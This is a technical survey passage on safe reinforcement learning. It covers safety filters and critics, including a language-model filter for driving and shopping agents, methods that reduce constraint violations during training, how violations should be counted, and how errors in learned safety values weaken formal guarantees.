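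The ReGuard filter is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained in simulators with the discounted safety update. Its raw score for each possible next word is used as a Q-value, so the same network evaluates proposed actions and generates replacements. The danger signal measures outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the amount by which a shopping cart exceeds its budget.

The main test was to drive a car past two obstacles using only a written description of the scene. When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of five general-purpose models without special training, succeeded in 39.5%. A filter with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85.2%. However, ReGuard's critic overestimated safety, rejecting only 56% of the proposals after which ReGuard's own recovery actions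 could not prevent a failure.

In a shopping test with a $50 budget, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver played by another language model. It intervened in 62% of steps and cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who followed only urgent advice, the failure rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

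The driving experiments also showed why the critic has to predict more than one action ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a recovery policy that drove well on its own. The success rate hardly improved, because the monitor flagged the danger only when the car could no longer recover. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that use software tools. Monitors detected violations, but the agents often could not find a safe way to continue after an action was rejected.

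ReGuard has no formal guarantee and needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, obtain a statistical guarantee, but their method is model-based. They describe the agent's situation with a short list of true-or-false variables, such as whether it is inside a protected directory, and estimate from logs how each type of action changes them. Their filter permits only actions that keep the worst-case probability of irreversible harm below a chosen limit, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. The limit holds for any agent behind the filter, so a developer can replace the language model without repeating the analysis.

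Tests with seven agents, six of them built on language models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The guarantee requires that the listed facts include everything that affects what happens next, that engineers know every possible result of each action, and that the agent can always stop safely. A program that edits files can usually stop safely at any point, but a moving car cannot.

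## Reducing violations during training

A safety filter can stop an unsafe action only after its critic has learned to recognise it, and most critics learn this from violations. A learner that starts with no information about danger cannot avoid all violations, so every method for reducing them needs something in advance. This can be earlier data that include failures, an easier environment or a simulator, a safe starting policy, enough data to fit a dynamics model, or a person who intervenes. In most of the experiments below, a violation ends the episode, so the figures are counts of episodes with a violation, not of steps.

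### Earlier data that include failures

Three papers from 2020 used safety critics to make exploration safer. These critics estimate the probability Q(s, a) that the current policy will cause a violation after taking action a in state s. They learn it with the same kind of update as RESPO's risk estimate, where the target is 1 if the action causes a violation immediately and otherwise γ times the average Q of the policy's next action. Because Q is a probability, the user has to choose the threshold above which an action counts as too risky, while the safety value V has a natural threshold of 0. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares such critics with the true safety value for the double integrator (the cart). The critic from SQRL, one of the three methods, captured most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

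*Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduces SQRL, which first trains a policy and a critic in an easier environment, then fine-tunes the policy on the target task while the critic rejects actions that look too risky. On a simulated task called "drunk spider", every method in the comparison learned to perform well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%.

*Recovery RL* (2020) trains its critic on recorded violations before the task policy takes its first step. The task policy is then trained only to maximize reward, and a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the critic predicts a likely violation. This is an early form of the switching filter. Its ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of earlier methods on six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a physical robot. A method can have a high ratio and still have many violations.

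The third method trains its critic to overestimate risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, prove an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure at every training iteration. However, *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* points out that this training makes the critic cautious only on average. For example, the critic could overestimate the risk by 0.3 in the middle of the cart's track and underestimate it by 0.2 near the walls, where the error matters.

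Luo and Ma later ran SQRL and Recovery RL on four small tasks. They gave both methods 40,000 recorded steps, half from a random policy and half from a safe one, and did not count the violations in those steps. Both methods still had at least 80 unsafe episodes on the simple pendulum. Luo and Ma also ran SAC, a standard algorithm with no safety critic, with a safe starting policy and a penalty of 30 for each violation. SAC had about as many unsafe episodes as SQRL and Recovery RL on three of the tasks. On the fourth, SAC had the fewest violations of the earlier methods, and Recovery RL had the most.

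The settings Luo and Ma chose for Recovery RL, a discount factor of 0.6 and a risk threshold of 0.5, may explain part of this. A violation that is certain to happen on the third step gets a value of at most 0.6² = 0.36, which is below the threshold, so the recovery policy takes over only one or two steps before the violation. The cart at p = 0.8 and v = 0.8 passes the limit on the seventh step even under full braking. The value of that state would be about 0.05, so the recovery policy would not take over and the cart could still accelerate.

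There may also be many uncounted violations. A pendulum episode lasts at most 200 steps, so 20,000 random steps contain at least 100 episodes. If the pole fell in most of them, the recordings contain about as many violations as the 80 that were counted.

### An easier environment or a simulator

SQRL fine-tunes a single policy for both environments. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, instead train a safety policy in a simulator, freeze it, and then train a second policy to reach goal positions while the safety policy protects it. They used a cart balancing a pole and a drone, both of which fail if the controller does nothing. The safety policy has no information about goals, but it can protect the learner even in places it has not encountered before, because balancing works the same way everywhere on the track.

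At every step, the safety critics estimate how long the safety policy would need to return the system to a stable state, and the worst danger signal that would follow. Each critic predicts a range of outcomes, and the algorithm uses the average of the worst 10%. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when the estimated time to reach a stable state exceeds 70 steps or the estimated danger signal comes within 0.1 of the limit. The goal-seeking policy regains control when the estimated time for its action falls below 30 steps.

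The cart made at most 27 mistakes in any run of 500,000 steps, and the drone at most 7 in a million. Some runs had none. On the cart, this protection reduced the share of goals reached from about 98% to 70%, partly because some goals lie close to the end of the track. Setting both thresholds to 30 steps prevented mistakes in every run, but the cart then reached very few goals.

Most of the difference between runs came from pretraining. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs. One policy allowed no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. Every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely just beforehand, which suggests that the simulator training had rarely covered those states. An engineer who trains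 only one safety policy and sees no mistakes may therefore have got a good policy by chance.

The pretraining took 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone, with episodes starting from any state the researchers chose. They did not count mistakes made during pretraining, which is reasonable if pretraining happens in a simulator and the second phase on a real machine. In this experiment, both phases ran in simulation with the same physics, so the results do not show how many more mistakes would occur if the simulator differed from the machine.

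### A safe starting policy

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets the stricter requirement that training should never visit an unsafe state. The learner collects all its data with a behaviour policy that stays inside the safe set. This policy has to vary its actions so that the learner can compare them, but it doesn't have to be good at the task.

A learner that never sees a bad outcome has no evidence against the actions it never tries. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, including these. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with an average weighted by the behaviour policy π_b:

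target = r + γλ · ln(sum over a′ of π_b(a′|s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ)).

Suppose the behaviour policy only ever brakes or coasts in the next state. The formula gives every action at least a small probability, so it uses 69% for braking, 30% for coasting and 1% for accelerating. The learned values are 1 for braking and 2 for coasting, and the network extrapolates a value of 5 for accelerating. Ordinary Q-learning would use 5 as the value of the next state, while the weighted formula with λ = 1 gives 1.72.

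The final policy chooses each action in proportion to its term in the sum. In this example it would accelerate 27% of the time, although nobody has tested that action. With λ = 5 the share falls to 2%, but the policy then stays close to the behaviour policy and gains little reward. The final policy can therefore be unsafe even when training was safe.

Lim and colleagues tested the method in two small environments, CartPole and a 16-cell grid called FrozenLake. On FrozenLake, the learned policies did better than the behaviour policy. On CartPole, the method reached the best possible result with a hand-made behaviour policy. It did poorly when the behaviour policy was a network imitating recorded continuous actions. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that such a network may leave the safe set, and that in practice their method allows a small chance of visiting unsafe states. They compared safety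 on CartPole by the largest pole angle at a given score.

The method avoids violations because someone has identified the dangers in advance. For small environments, Lim and colleagues suggest listing the unsafe actions in each state by hand. The learner then learns to earn reward within a safe region, but does not learn where that region ends.

### A safe policy and a dynamics model

With a dynamics model, a learner can find part of that boundary without crossing it. Suppose the cart's first trials show only that full braking slows it at a rate between 0.8 and 1. From p = 0.5 and v = 0.95 it would stop somewhere between 0.95 and 1.06, so the learner has to avoid this state, but it can still test its brakes at lower speeds. Once it knows that the rate is at least 0.95, the furthest possible stopping point is 0.975 and the learner can safely enter the state. It has enlarged its safe set without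 hitting a wall, because the brakes work the same way at low and high speeds.

CRABS, the algorithm from Luo and Ma, does this with neural networks. It starts with a description of the unsafe states and a safe policy that earns almost no reward. It then repeats four steps.

1. It certifies the current policy by fitting a barrier function b. The form of the network ensures that b is positive at the start and negative in unsafe states. A search over 10,000 candidate states looks for places where b ≥ 0 but the policy's next state might have b < 0, and training corrects b there.
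2. It explores with a noisy version of the certified policy. At each step it draws 100 candidate actions and executes one that keeps b ≥ 0 according to the dynamics model. If none does, it executes the certified policy's own action.
3. It refits the dynamics model, a group of five networks, to all the data so far. A next state counts as possible if any of the five predicts it.
4. It improves the policy's reward, subject to the condition that b still certifies the policy.

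As the five networks agree in more places, the algorithm can certify more states. Training b also includes a term that discourages the certified set from shrinking between rounds, since a small set would leave little to explore.

Three of the four test tasks reward the learner for going close to the safety limit. In one, a pendulum has to lean as far as it can without falling. In another, a cart has to move far from the centre while keeping its pole within about 11 degrees of upright. The pendulum tasks have two state variables and the cart tasks have four. CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task and earned reasonable rewards, though SAC earned more on both cart tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned barrier with a hand-designed one, CRABS had many violations and earned low rewards.

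The result depends on the true next state lying within the range of the five networks' predictions. Networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee, and they say that how to ensure a model is well calibrated is an open question. They also found that models became harder to fit accurately as the number of state variables grew, and left larger systems to future work.

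CRABS is model-based and uses its dynamics model to learn what it would otherwise have to learn from violations. Its count of zero training violations leaves out those in the run that produced its safe starting policy. In that run, Luo and Ma trained SAC for 100,000 steps, checked the policy every 10,000 steps and took the first safe one.

#### Keeping a trusted policy in reserve

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses a similar combination on larger systems, but with an expected-cost constraint. Its safe policy, the prior, comes from a simulator or recorded data and stays available throughout training. Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior. It executes the action only if the sum is below the limit.

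Suppose the limit is 25 and the episode has already cost 10. The model predicts a further cost of 9 under the prior, and the algorithm adds 7 because the model is uncertain there. The sum is 26, so the prior takes over immediately. When more data have reduced the uncertainty term to 2, the sum is 21 and the learner can try the action. (The actual algorithm discounts later costs.)

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior would take over. The reward for ending is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would still earn, so the policy learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more.

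The paper proves that, with high probability, the average discounted cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated and that, from every state, the prior incurs no more cost than the best policy that satisfies the limit. This last assumption is strong because exploration can lead to states that the prior's training did not cover. The guarantee still permits violations because it limits only the average cost.

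SOOPER kept within its limits on five simulated tasks where the prior came from a system with different dynamics, and on one where its only input was camera images. It also trained on a physical race car, making 60 decisions per second to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, it stayed within the cost limit and ended with about twice the prior's reward. The prior for the main car experiment came from a simulator built on equations of motion, and the prior for one simulated navigation task came from 2 million recorded steps.

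### A dynamics model without a safe policy

If no safe policy exists yet, a learner can fit its first model to data from a random or unsafe policy. The violations then happen early, before the model is good enough to prevent them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* starts with random data and then plans about ten steps ahead. It treats an unsafe state as permanent, with a reward of −C at every later step, and calculates how large C must be. With H as the longest possible delay between an irrecoverable state and the violation, an unsafe action always looks worse than a safe one when

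C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C only has to exceed 0.106 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100, because the learner receives the penalty at every later step. The formula avoids the trial and error of choosing a penalty weight, but it assumes exact values, and H is unknown for most systems. On four simulated robots, one of them a humanoid, the method reached rewards similar to those of several model-free methods, including Recovery RL and SQRL, with far fewer violations.

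Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety filter entirely inside a learned model. The filter must avoid both failures and state-action pairs for which the model is uncertain. As the learner gathers new data under the filter's protection, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter becomes less restrictive. In a test on the cart-pole system, the model's one-step error was below 0.01 for every tested state-action pair classed as certain, and the region where the model was accurate was considerably larger than the region classed as certain.

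The cart had to drive almost to the end of its track without dropping the pole, and the learner failed at most once in each of ten runs. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables, it also had at least 100 times fewer failures than PPO-Lagrangian and the other methods compared.

These counts exclude violations made while collecting the first dataset. For the cart, that dataset has 30,000 steps from a stabilising controller, with noise added and every second action replaced by a random one. For Walker, it has 4 million steps, a hundred times the 40,000 collected in each later round. Eisele and colleagues gathered these data without safety constraints. The comparison is fair in one respect, because PPO-Lagrangian and the other filter-learning method also trained for the same number of steps before counting began. But on a real robot, the failures in those 4 million steps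 would matter too. Eisele and colleagues point out that logs from any other controller could replace these data.

### A person who intervenes

A person can recognise many dangers without a critic or a model. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch a learner play Atari games for four hours and block dangerous actions before they took effect. They then trained a second network, the blocker, to imitate the human's decisions and take over from the human.

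When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without slowing the learner down. An ordinary learner failed on the same games because of catastrophic forgetting. Once it had learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stopped receiving examples of it, and later training overwrote what it had learned. The blocker does not have this problem as long as it stays in place.

The success did not extend to harder cases. Saunders and colleagues calculate that their version would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments. The labour grows as dangerous actions become rarer. Suppose that a blocker needs 500 examples of dangerous actions, and that a person can judge ten actions per second. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the person has to watch for about 83 minutes. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the person has to watch for almost 1,400 hours. A blocker also has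 examples only of the dangers that came up while the person was watching, but a learner that improves will reach new situations later.

With physical machines, reaction time also matters. At v = 0.8 the cart needs a distance of 0.32 to stop, so braking must begin by p = 0.68. A person who takes 0.2 time units to react must decide to brake by p = 0.52, when the cart is still 0.48 from the wall, and will act too late if they wait until it looks close.

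Robot learning still relies on people in this way. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several systems that learn from human takeovers. One treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, and another stores the operator's corrections as demonstrations. In most of these systems, the operator still has to watch, decide when to step in and choose the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these three tasks to an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps the human operator as a backup.

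### Counting violations honestly

A low violation count can also mean that the learner has not learned the task. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) tested CAP, which adds a penalty for model uncertainty to every predicted cost. The penalty's weight adjusts to the real cost, as a Lagrange multiplier does. The two tasks were a running robot with a speed limit and a racing car that must never skid. Each episode has 1,000 steps and counts as unsafe if its cost exceeds the cost limit.

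| Task and method | Steps | Reward | Unsafe episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 0 |
| Running robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 108 |
| Running robot, CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 1.7 |
| Racing car, PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 101.3 |
| Racing car, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 101.3 |
| Racing car, CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 93.3 |

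After 100,000 steps, PPO-Lagrangian looks safer than CAP on the running robot only because its robot cannot yet run fast enough to break the limit. By the time it earns about the same reward as CAP, it has had 108 unsafe episodes. On the racing car, PPO-Lagrangian has no further violations after 200,000 steps, but its reward is lower than the 3.9 that random driving earns. CAP's car does drive, but almost half of its 200 episodes were unsafe. Comparing violations at equal reward avoids mistaking poor performance for safety, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* makes this comparison possible by plotting reward against total violations.

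Tuning runs cause violations as well. Luo and Ma tried four penalty sizes for SAC, and the run with the largest penalty had around 167 violations. If the others had about as many, a search on a real machine would cause more than 650 violations before the official run began.

A count of the violations a method needs should include those recorded in any accident logs it reuses and those made while training any safety policy it relies on, because the next practitioner may have neither the logs nor the policy. For a practitioner who already has one of them, it makes sense to count only new violations. Reusing old logs causes no new harm, and a safety policy that protects twenty tasks spreads the violations from its training over all of them.

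| Method | Supplied in advance | Violations counted | Violations left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL and Recovery RL, as run by Luo and Ma | 40,000 recorded steps, half from a random policy | at least 80 unsafe episodes on a pendulum | those in the recordings |
| Goal-reaching with a safety policy | 2 to 2.5 million simulator steps | 0 to 27 per run (cart), at most 7 (drone) | those in the simulator |
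| Safe-support Q-learning | a varied policy that stays in the safe set | pole angle measured instead | those behind the supplied policy or data |
| CRABS | a safe policy and the set of unsafe states | 0 on four tasks | those in the SAC run that produced the policy |
| SOOPER | a safe prior policy | average cost, always within the limit | those in the prior's training or data |
| Eisele and colleagues' filter | 30,000 steps (cart) or 4 million (Walker) | at most 1 per run (cart) | those in the first dataset |
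| Human blocking | four hours of human attention | 0 for simple catastrophes | none, if the human missed nothing |

A report of training violations should count from the first recorded step and include pretraining, tuning and every discarded run. It should list violations on real machines separately from those in simulators, give the reward reached at the same point, and include the worst run as well as the average. If nobody knows how many violations occurred in producing a supplied policy or dataset, the report should list the number as "unknown", not 0.

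## What errors in the learned value do to a guarantee

A learner that has caused few violations has few examples of danger to learn from, so its safety critic is likely to contain errors. The proof that a filter keeps a system safe does not allow for these errors, because it requires every action with a Q of at most 0 to keep the system in the safe set. A filter that uses a fitted network has only an estimate of Q, and an action whose estimate is at most 0 may lead to an irrecoverable state.

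Proofs that training converges do not close this gap. Ganai and colleagues point out in their reachability survey that networks can forget what they have learned, which makes it hard to guarantee safety after any limited amount of training.

### How one-step errors add up

Let TQ stand for the right-hand side of the discounted safety equation, computed from the network's own estimates:

TQ(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

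The one-step error is the difference between Q and TQ. Let e be its largest size over all states and actions, and let E be the largest difference between Q and the exact solution Q*. The exact solution satisfies Q* = TQ*, so for every state and action

|Q − Q*| ≤ |Q − TQ| + |TQ − TQ*| ≤ e + γE.

The first term is at most e by definition. The second is at most γE because the discounted update is a contraction, as Chen and colleagues note. Since this holds where the difference is largest, E ≤ e + γE, and therefore

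E ≤ e/(1 − γ).

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves the same bound for ordinary sums of rewards. It also shows that no smaller bound holds in general, because for any system and policy some estimate reaches this one.

With γ = 0.99 and a one-step error of 0.01, the bound is 1.0. The cart's V is never below −1, so a filter that allowed for an error of 1.0 could accept only a cart at rest in the exact centre of the track.

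In one respect, errors in the learned value do less harm with the safety equation than with a sum of rewards. TQ is never below h(s), so Q is never below h(s) − e, and a clearly unsafe state, one with h(s) > e, cannot look safe. This bound does not help with irrecoverable states, where h(s) is still at or below 0.

Raising γ reduces the discount bias but weakens the bound. The table uses the earlier example of an unavoidable violation and shows how many steps before the violation the value first has the wrong sign. In the third column, every estimate is 0.01 below its target.

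| γ | First missed state, exact solution | First missed state, estimates 0.01 too low | Bound on E for e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 steps before | 3 steps before | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 34 steps before | 12 steps before | 1 |
| 0.999 | 337 steps before | 18 steps before | 10 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 gives ten times as much warning when the values are exact, but only six more steps when they have errors of 0.01. Even without a discount, the first missed state would be 19 steps before the violation, because the small errors add up.

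### Why a low training loss is not enough

The bound depends on the largest one-step error anywhere, while the training loss is an average over recorded transitions. A mean squared loss of 0.0001 could come from errors of 0.01 everywhere or from a single error of 1 among 10,000 otherwise perfect estimates. In the second case, a policy might still pass through the state with the large error in every episode.

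The loss also stays small when neighbouring estimates share an error. If every estimate is 0.2 too low, Q and TQ are too low by almost the same amount, and at γ = 0.99 the one-step error is only 0.002 wherever the main danger lies well ahead. On the cart, the 0.2 offset would make the irrecoverable state at p = 0.8 and v = 0.8 look safe, with a value of −0.08 instead of 0.12. A reward critic could still work with such an offset because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that the offset does matter in a cost critic, because its estimates have to be compared with a fixed limit.

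Fujimoto and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments. They compared a method that directly minimizes the one-step error with one that repeatedly fits the network to fixed targets. The direct method had smaller one-step errors but larger errors in the values, even with data from the policy they were evaluating. The discrepancy grew when the data came from a different policy.

When data is missing, the loss can be zero even if the learned value is wrong. Suppose a recording ends after the cart coasts from p = 0.4 to p = 0.8 at v = 0.8. The network has no data on what happens next and outputs a value of −0.1 for p = 0.8. The target for coasting is then 0.01 × (−0.6) + 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.105. If the network outputs −0.105 for coasting, the loss is zero, although coasting has made a collision unavoidable. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever a relevant transition is missing, some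 wrong value function fits the remaining data perfectly.

### Choosing the action that looks safest

Errors can cause harm even if they average zero. Suppose a state is irrecoverable, every action has a true value of 0.2, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The more actions the filter compares, the more likely it is to find one that looks safe.

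| Actions compared | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 21% |
| 100 | −0.05 | 90% |
| 1,000 | −0.12 | almost 100% |

A real network makes similar errors for similar actions, so the errors at 100 neighbouring actions behave like a smaller number of independent errors. Training a backup policy to minimize Q also selects errors, as a search does, because it moves the policy's actions towards those where the critic is too optimistic.

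The lowest estimate also enters the training targets, which pass the error on to earlier states. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this accumulation in critics that predict total cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the error for CPO and the PID Lagrangian method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. They compared the critics' estimates during training with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost. Gao and colleagues argue that this contributes to violations during training, because dangerous states look safe and may offer high rewards. The safety equation also takes a minimum over actions, so it has the same weakness.

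Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states the learner has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The similarity between two states at distance l is 0.001/(l² + 0.001), which is 0.91 at a distance of 0.01 but only 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. MICE reduced violations considerably while earning about as much reward as the other methods. However, it offers no added protection against unsafe states unlike those already stored.

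### A critic that rarely saw the task

A critic can also be wrong because it was trained on different actions than those it evaluates. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues studied this in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), using a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their barrier function is called latent because its input is a compressed description of camera images, produced by another learned network. They train the critic inside a learned dynamics model, so the method is not model-free, but the critic scores actions directly at run time.

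Such a critic usually learns from the backup policy's behaviour. A backup policy that avoids spills by never grasping the bag produces hardly any data about grasping, but at run time the filter has to evaluate actions close to those of the task policy, which does grasp the bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore took half of the training trajectories from the task policy and half from the backup policy.

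They tested this change with a fixed lifting movement that always spilled the sweets without a filter. A filter trained without the task policy's data produced erratic movements and spilled in 20% of trials, more often than the filter trained on mixed data. The paper shows only ten runs per method, so the size of this difference is uncertain. In the FAITH experiment on the cart, the critic instead lacked data on the backup policy's actions, and safety also fell. A critic needs both kinds of data because it must evaluate the proposed action and identify a safe alternative.

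The second problem was that the danger signal, h, changed too abruptly. Nakamura and colleagues had only yes/no labels, and the output of a classifier trained on them jumps at the edge of failure. The learned value, V, then stays almost flat until just before failure, which gives the filter little basis for comparing actions earlier. They proved that limiting how steeply h changes also limits how steeply V changes, provided that nearby states do not move apart too quickly. They therefore penalized steep changes in h during training. On a simulated car, this reduced the largest one-step jump in h from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate.

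In the main test, the arm followed a task policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to grasp the bag. The table gives percentages of 60 trials. A trial counts as stalled if the robot spilled nothing but never lifted the bag.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switches to the backup policy | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Latent barrier, abrupt danger signal | 0 | 62 | 38 |
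| Latent barrier, smooth danger signal | 0 | 20 | 80 |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the flaw in the abrupt danger signal appeared only as stalled trials. With no spills in 60 trials, a true spill rate of up to about 5% remains plausible. Nakamura and colleagues state that their learned components rule out a formal guarantee.

### Margins that fail once the filter is in use

Engineers often add a safety margin based on errors measured in test data. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) shows how such a margin can fail when the policy changes. The paper's model-based filter converts the state into a longer list of features whose dynamics are approximately linear. It uses this Koopman model to find the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition. The margin is meant to cover the model's prediction error in 95% of steps.

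They first recorded a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions, then fitted the model and set the margin. On new episodes from the same policy, the margin covered the error in 94% to 96% of steps, as intended. They then measured coverage on other trained policies. The "little noise" columns show the result, and the "more noise" columns show the result after they improved the data collection.

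| Task | Median, little noise | Lowest, little noise | Median, more noise | Lowest, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| 2D quadrotor, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

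Coverage fell as the new policies' actions moved further from those in the recordings, because the original policy almost always did the same thing in the same state. If the cart's driver always brakes near the wall and nowhere else, the recordings can't show whether the cart slows down because of the brakes or because of its position. In one set of quadrotor recordings, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. The fitted model of the 3D quadrotor predicted the original policy's flights well, even though it had one of the four motors pushing in the wrong direction.

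Increasing the noise from 0.02 to 0.3 fixed most of the problem on the quadrotors. Recalculating the margin on data from the new policies, without refitting the model, restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. On one task, the margin then exceeded the largest correction the motors could make in one step. The better data were not enough for the two running robots, so Kushwaha and Biron also adjusted the margin during training, raising it after errors it did not cover and lowering it slowly otherwise. HalfCheetah broke its speed limit in 72.3% of steps without this adjustment and in 0.0% with it.

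The other part of their repair is to test complete episodes with the filter running. They choose a series of margins in advance and run 300 new episodes with the largest. If at most 8 are unsafe, they repeat the test with the next smaller margin, and they keep the last margin that passes. This limits the risk of an unsafe episode to 5% with 95% confidence, however inaccurate the model is. The limit applies only to the tested policy in the tested conditions.

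Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed, and none had more than 4% unsafe episodes in a further check. On Walker, however, the margins that passed reduced the average return from 2,546 to 318, because the robot stayed safe mainly by moving slowly.

### The assumptions behind the usual remedies

#### Safety margins

In the example with 100 unsafe actions, a margin of 0.2 (accepting only estimates of at most −0.2) reduces the chance of accepting at least one of them from 90% to 0.3%. But with this margin, the filter also refuses a safe action with a true value of −0.1 in 84% of cases.

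A margin guarantees safety only if it covers the critic's worst error, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know in general when a limit on that error holds. Too small a margin leads to violations, while too large a margin leads to constant corrections or to states where the filter finds no acceptable action.

A larger margin does not fix every failure. Kushwaha and Biron tested a simulated robot in a corridor, where the robot has to turn before it can push itself away from a wall. Their filter checks only one step ahead, and with SAC as the learner, 26% of episodes were unsafe. None of these policies passed the episode test even with eight times the original margin, because the larger margins required corrections that the robot could not make in one step.

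Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calculate a margin for a learned safety value from test data. They take one state from each of many runs, let the backup policy continue from there, and record how much the learned value overestimated safety. For 95% coverage, the margin is roughly the 95th percentile of these errors. This method, called conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the network, but it requires the states met in use to be statistically interchangeable with the test states. Adding the margin can break this requirement because it changes when the filter intervenes and therefore which states the system reaches. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second test on complete runs.

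Coverage of 95% per state is also weak protection over a long episode, since it allows about 50 uncovered errors in 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for the whole episode by adding up the risks of each step would require 99.995% coverage per step. With one test state per run, that takes almost 20,000 runs.

#### Ensembles and pessimistic critics

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. The Jenga robot used disagreement among such networks to detect unfamiliar states. Using an ensemble relies on the assumption that the networks agree where they have data and disagree elsewhere, which Eisele and colleagues state for dynamics models.

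Disagreement between the networks can't reveal an error they all share. Five critics trained with γ = 0.9 could agree that a state four steps before an unavoidable violation is safe, because discounting biases them all in the same way. In a random system, the networks may also disagree because outcomes vary, not because data are missing. Seo and colleagues warn that a filter that doesn't distinguish these two causes may accept unsafe actions in unfamiliar situations or become too cautious in familiar ones.

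The rule for combining the networks also matters. The ensemble from Tabbara and colleagues overrides the task policy only if every critic rates the next state unsafe, so the outcome depends on the most favourable critic. This exploits errors in the same way as picking the most favourable action. If five critics had independent errors of the size in the earlier example, and their calibrated margins were left out, the chance that at least one would wrongly accept an unsafe action would be 11%, compared with 2% for a single critic.

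A pessimistic critic avoids this by using the ensemble's average estimate of danger plus k standard deviations. With k = 2, the filter accepts an action with an average of −0.1 if the standard deviation is 0.02, since the total is −0.06, but refuses it if the standard deviation is 0.1, since the total is then 0.1. The margin is large only where the critics disagree. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses this rule for a cost critic and notes that it reduces the range of policies the learner may choose. Too much pessimism lowers the reward, but too little may go unnoticed until a violation, because critics that are wrong in the same way don't disagree.

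#### Wider data

Of these remedies, only collecting more varied data makes the critic more accurate. It works if the practitioner can anticipate which states and actions the filter will evaluate. Nakamura and colleagues could anticipate them because their task policy was fixed before they trained the critic. A replacement policy might propose movements that neither half of their data contains.

More varied data can also introduce new errors. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's noisier recordings, an angle passed 180 degrees and reappeared as −180 degrees. That jump distorted the whole fitted model until they corrected how it represented angles. On a real machine, collecting varied data near the edge of the safe set would also cause constraint violations.

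A practitioner can check whether the data were wide enough by running the system with the final policy and comparing the critic's predictions with what happens. The Koopman study showed that a low error on the original recordings is not sufficient.

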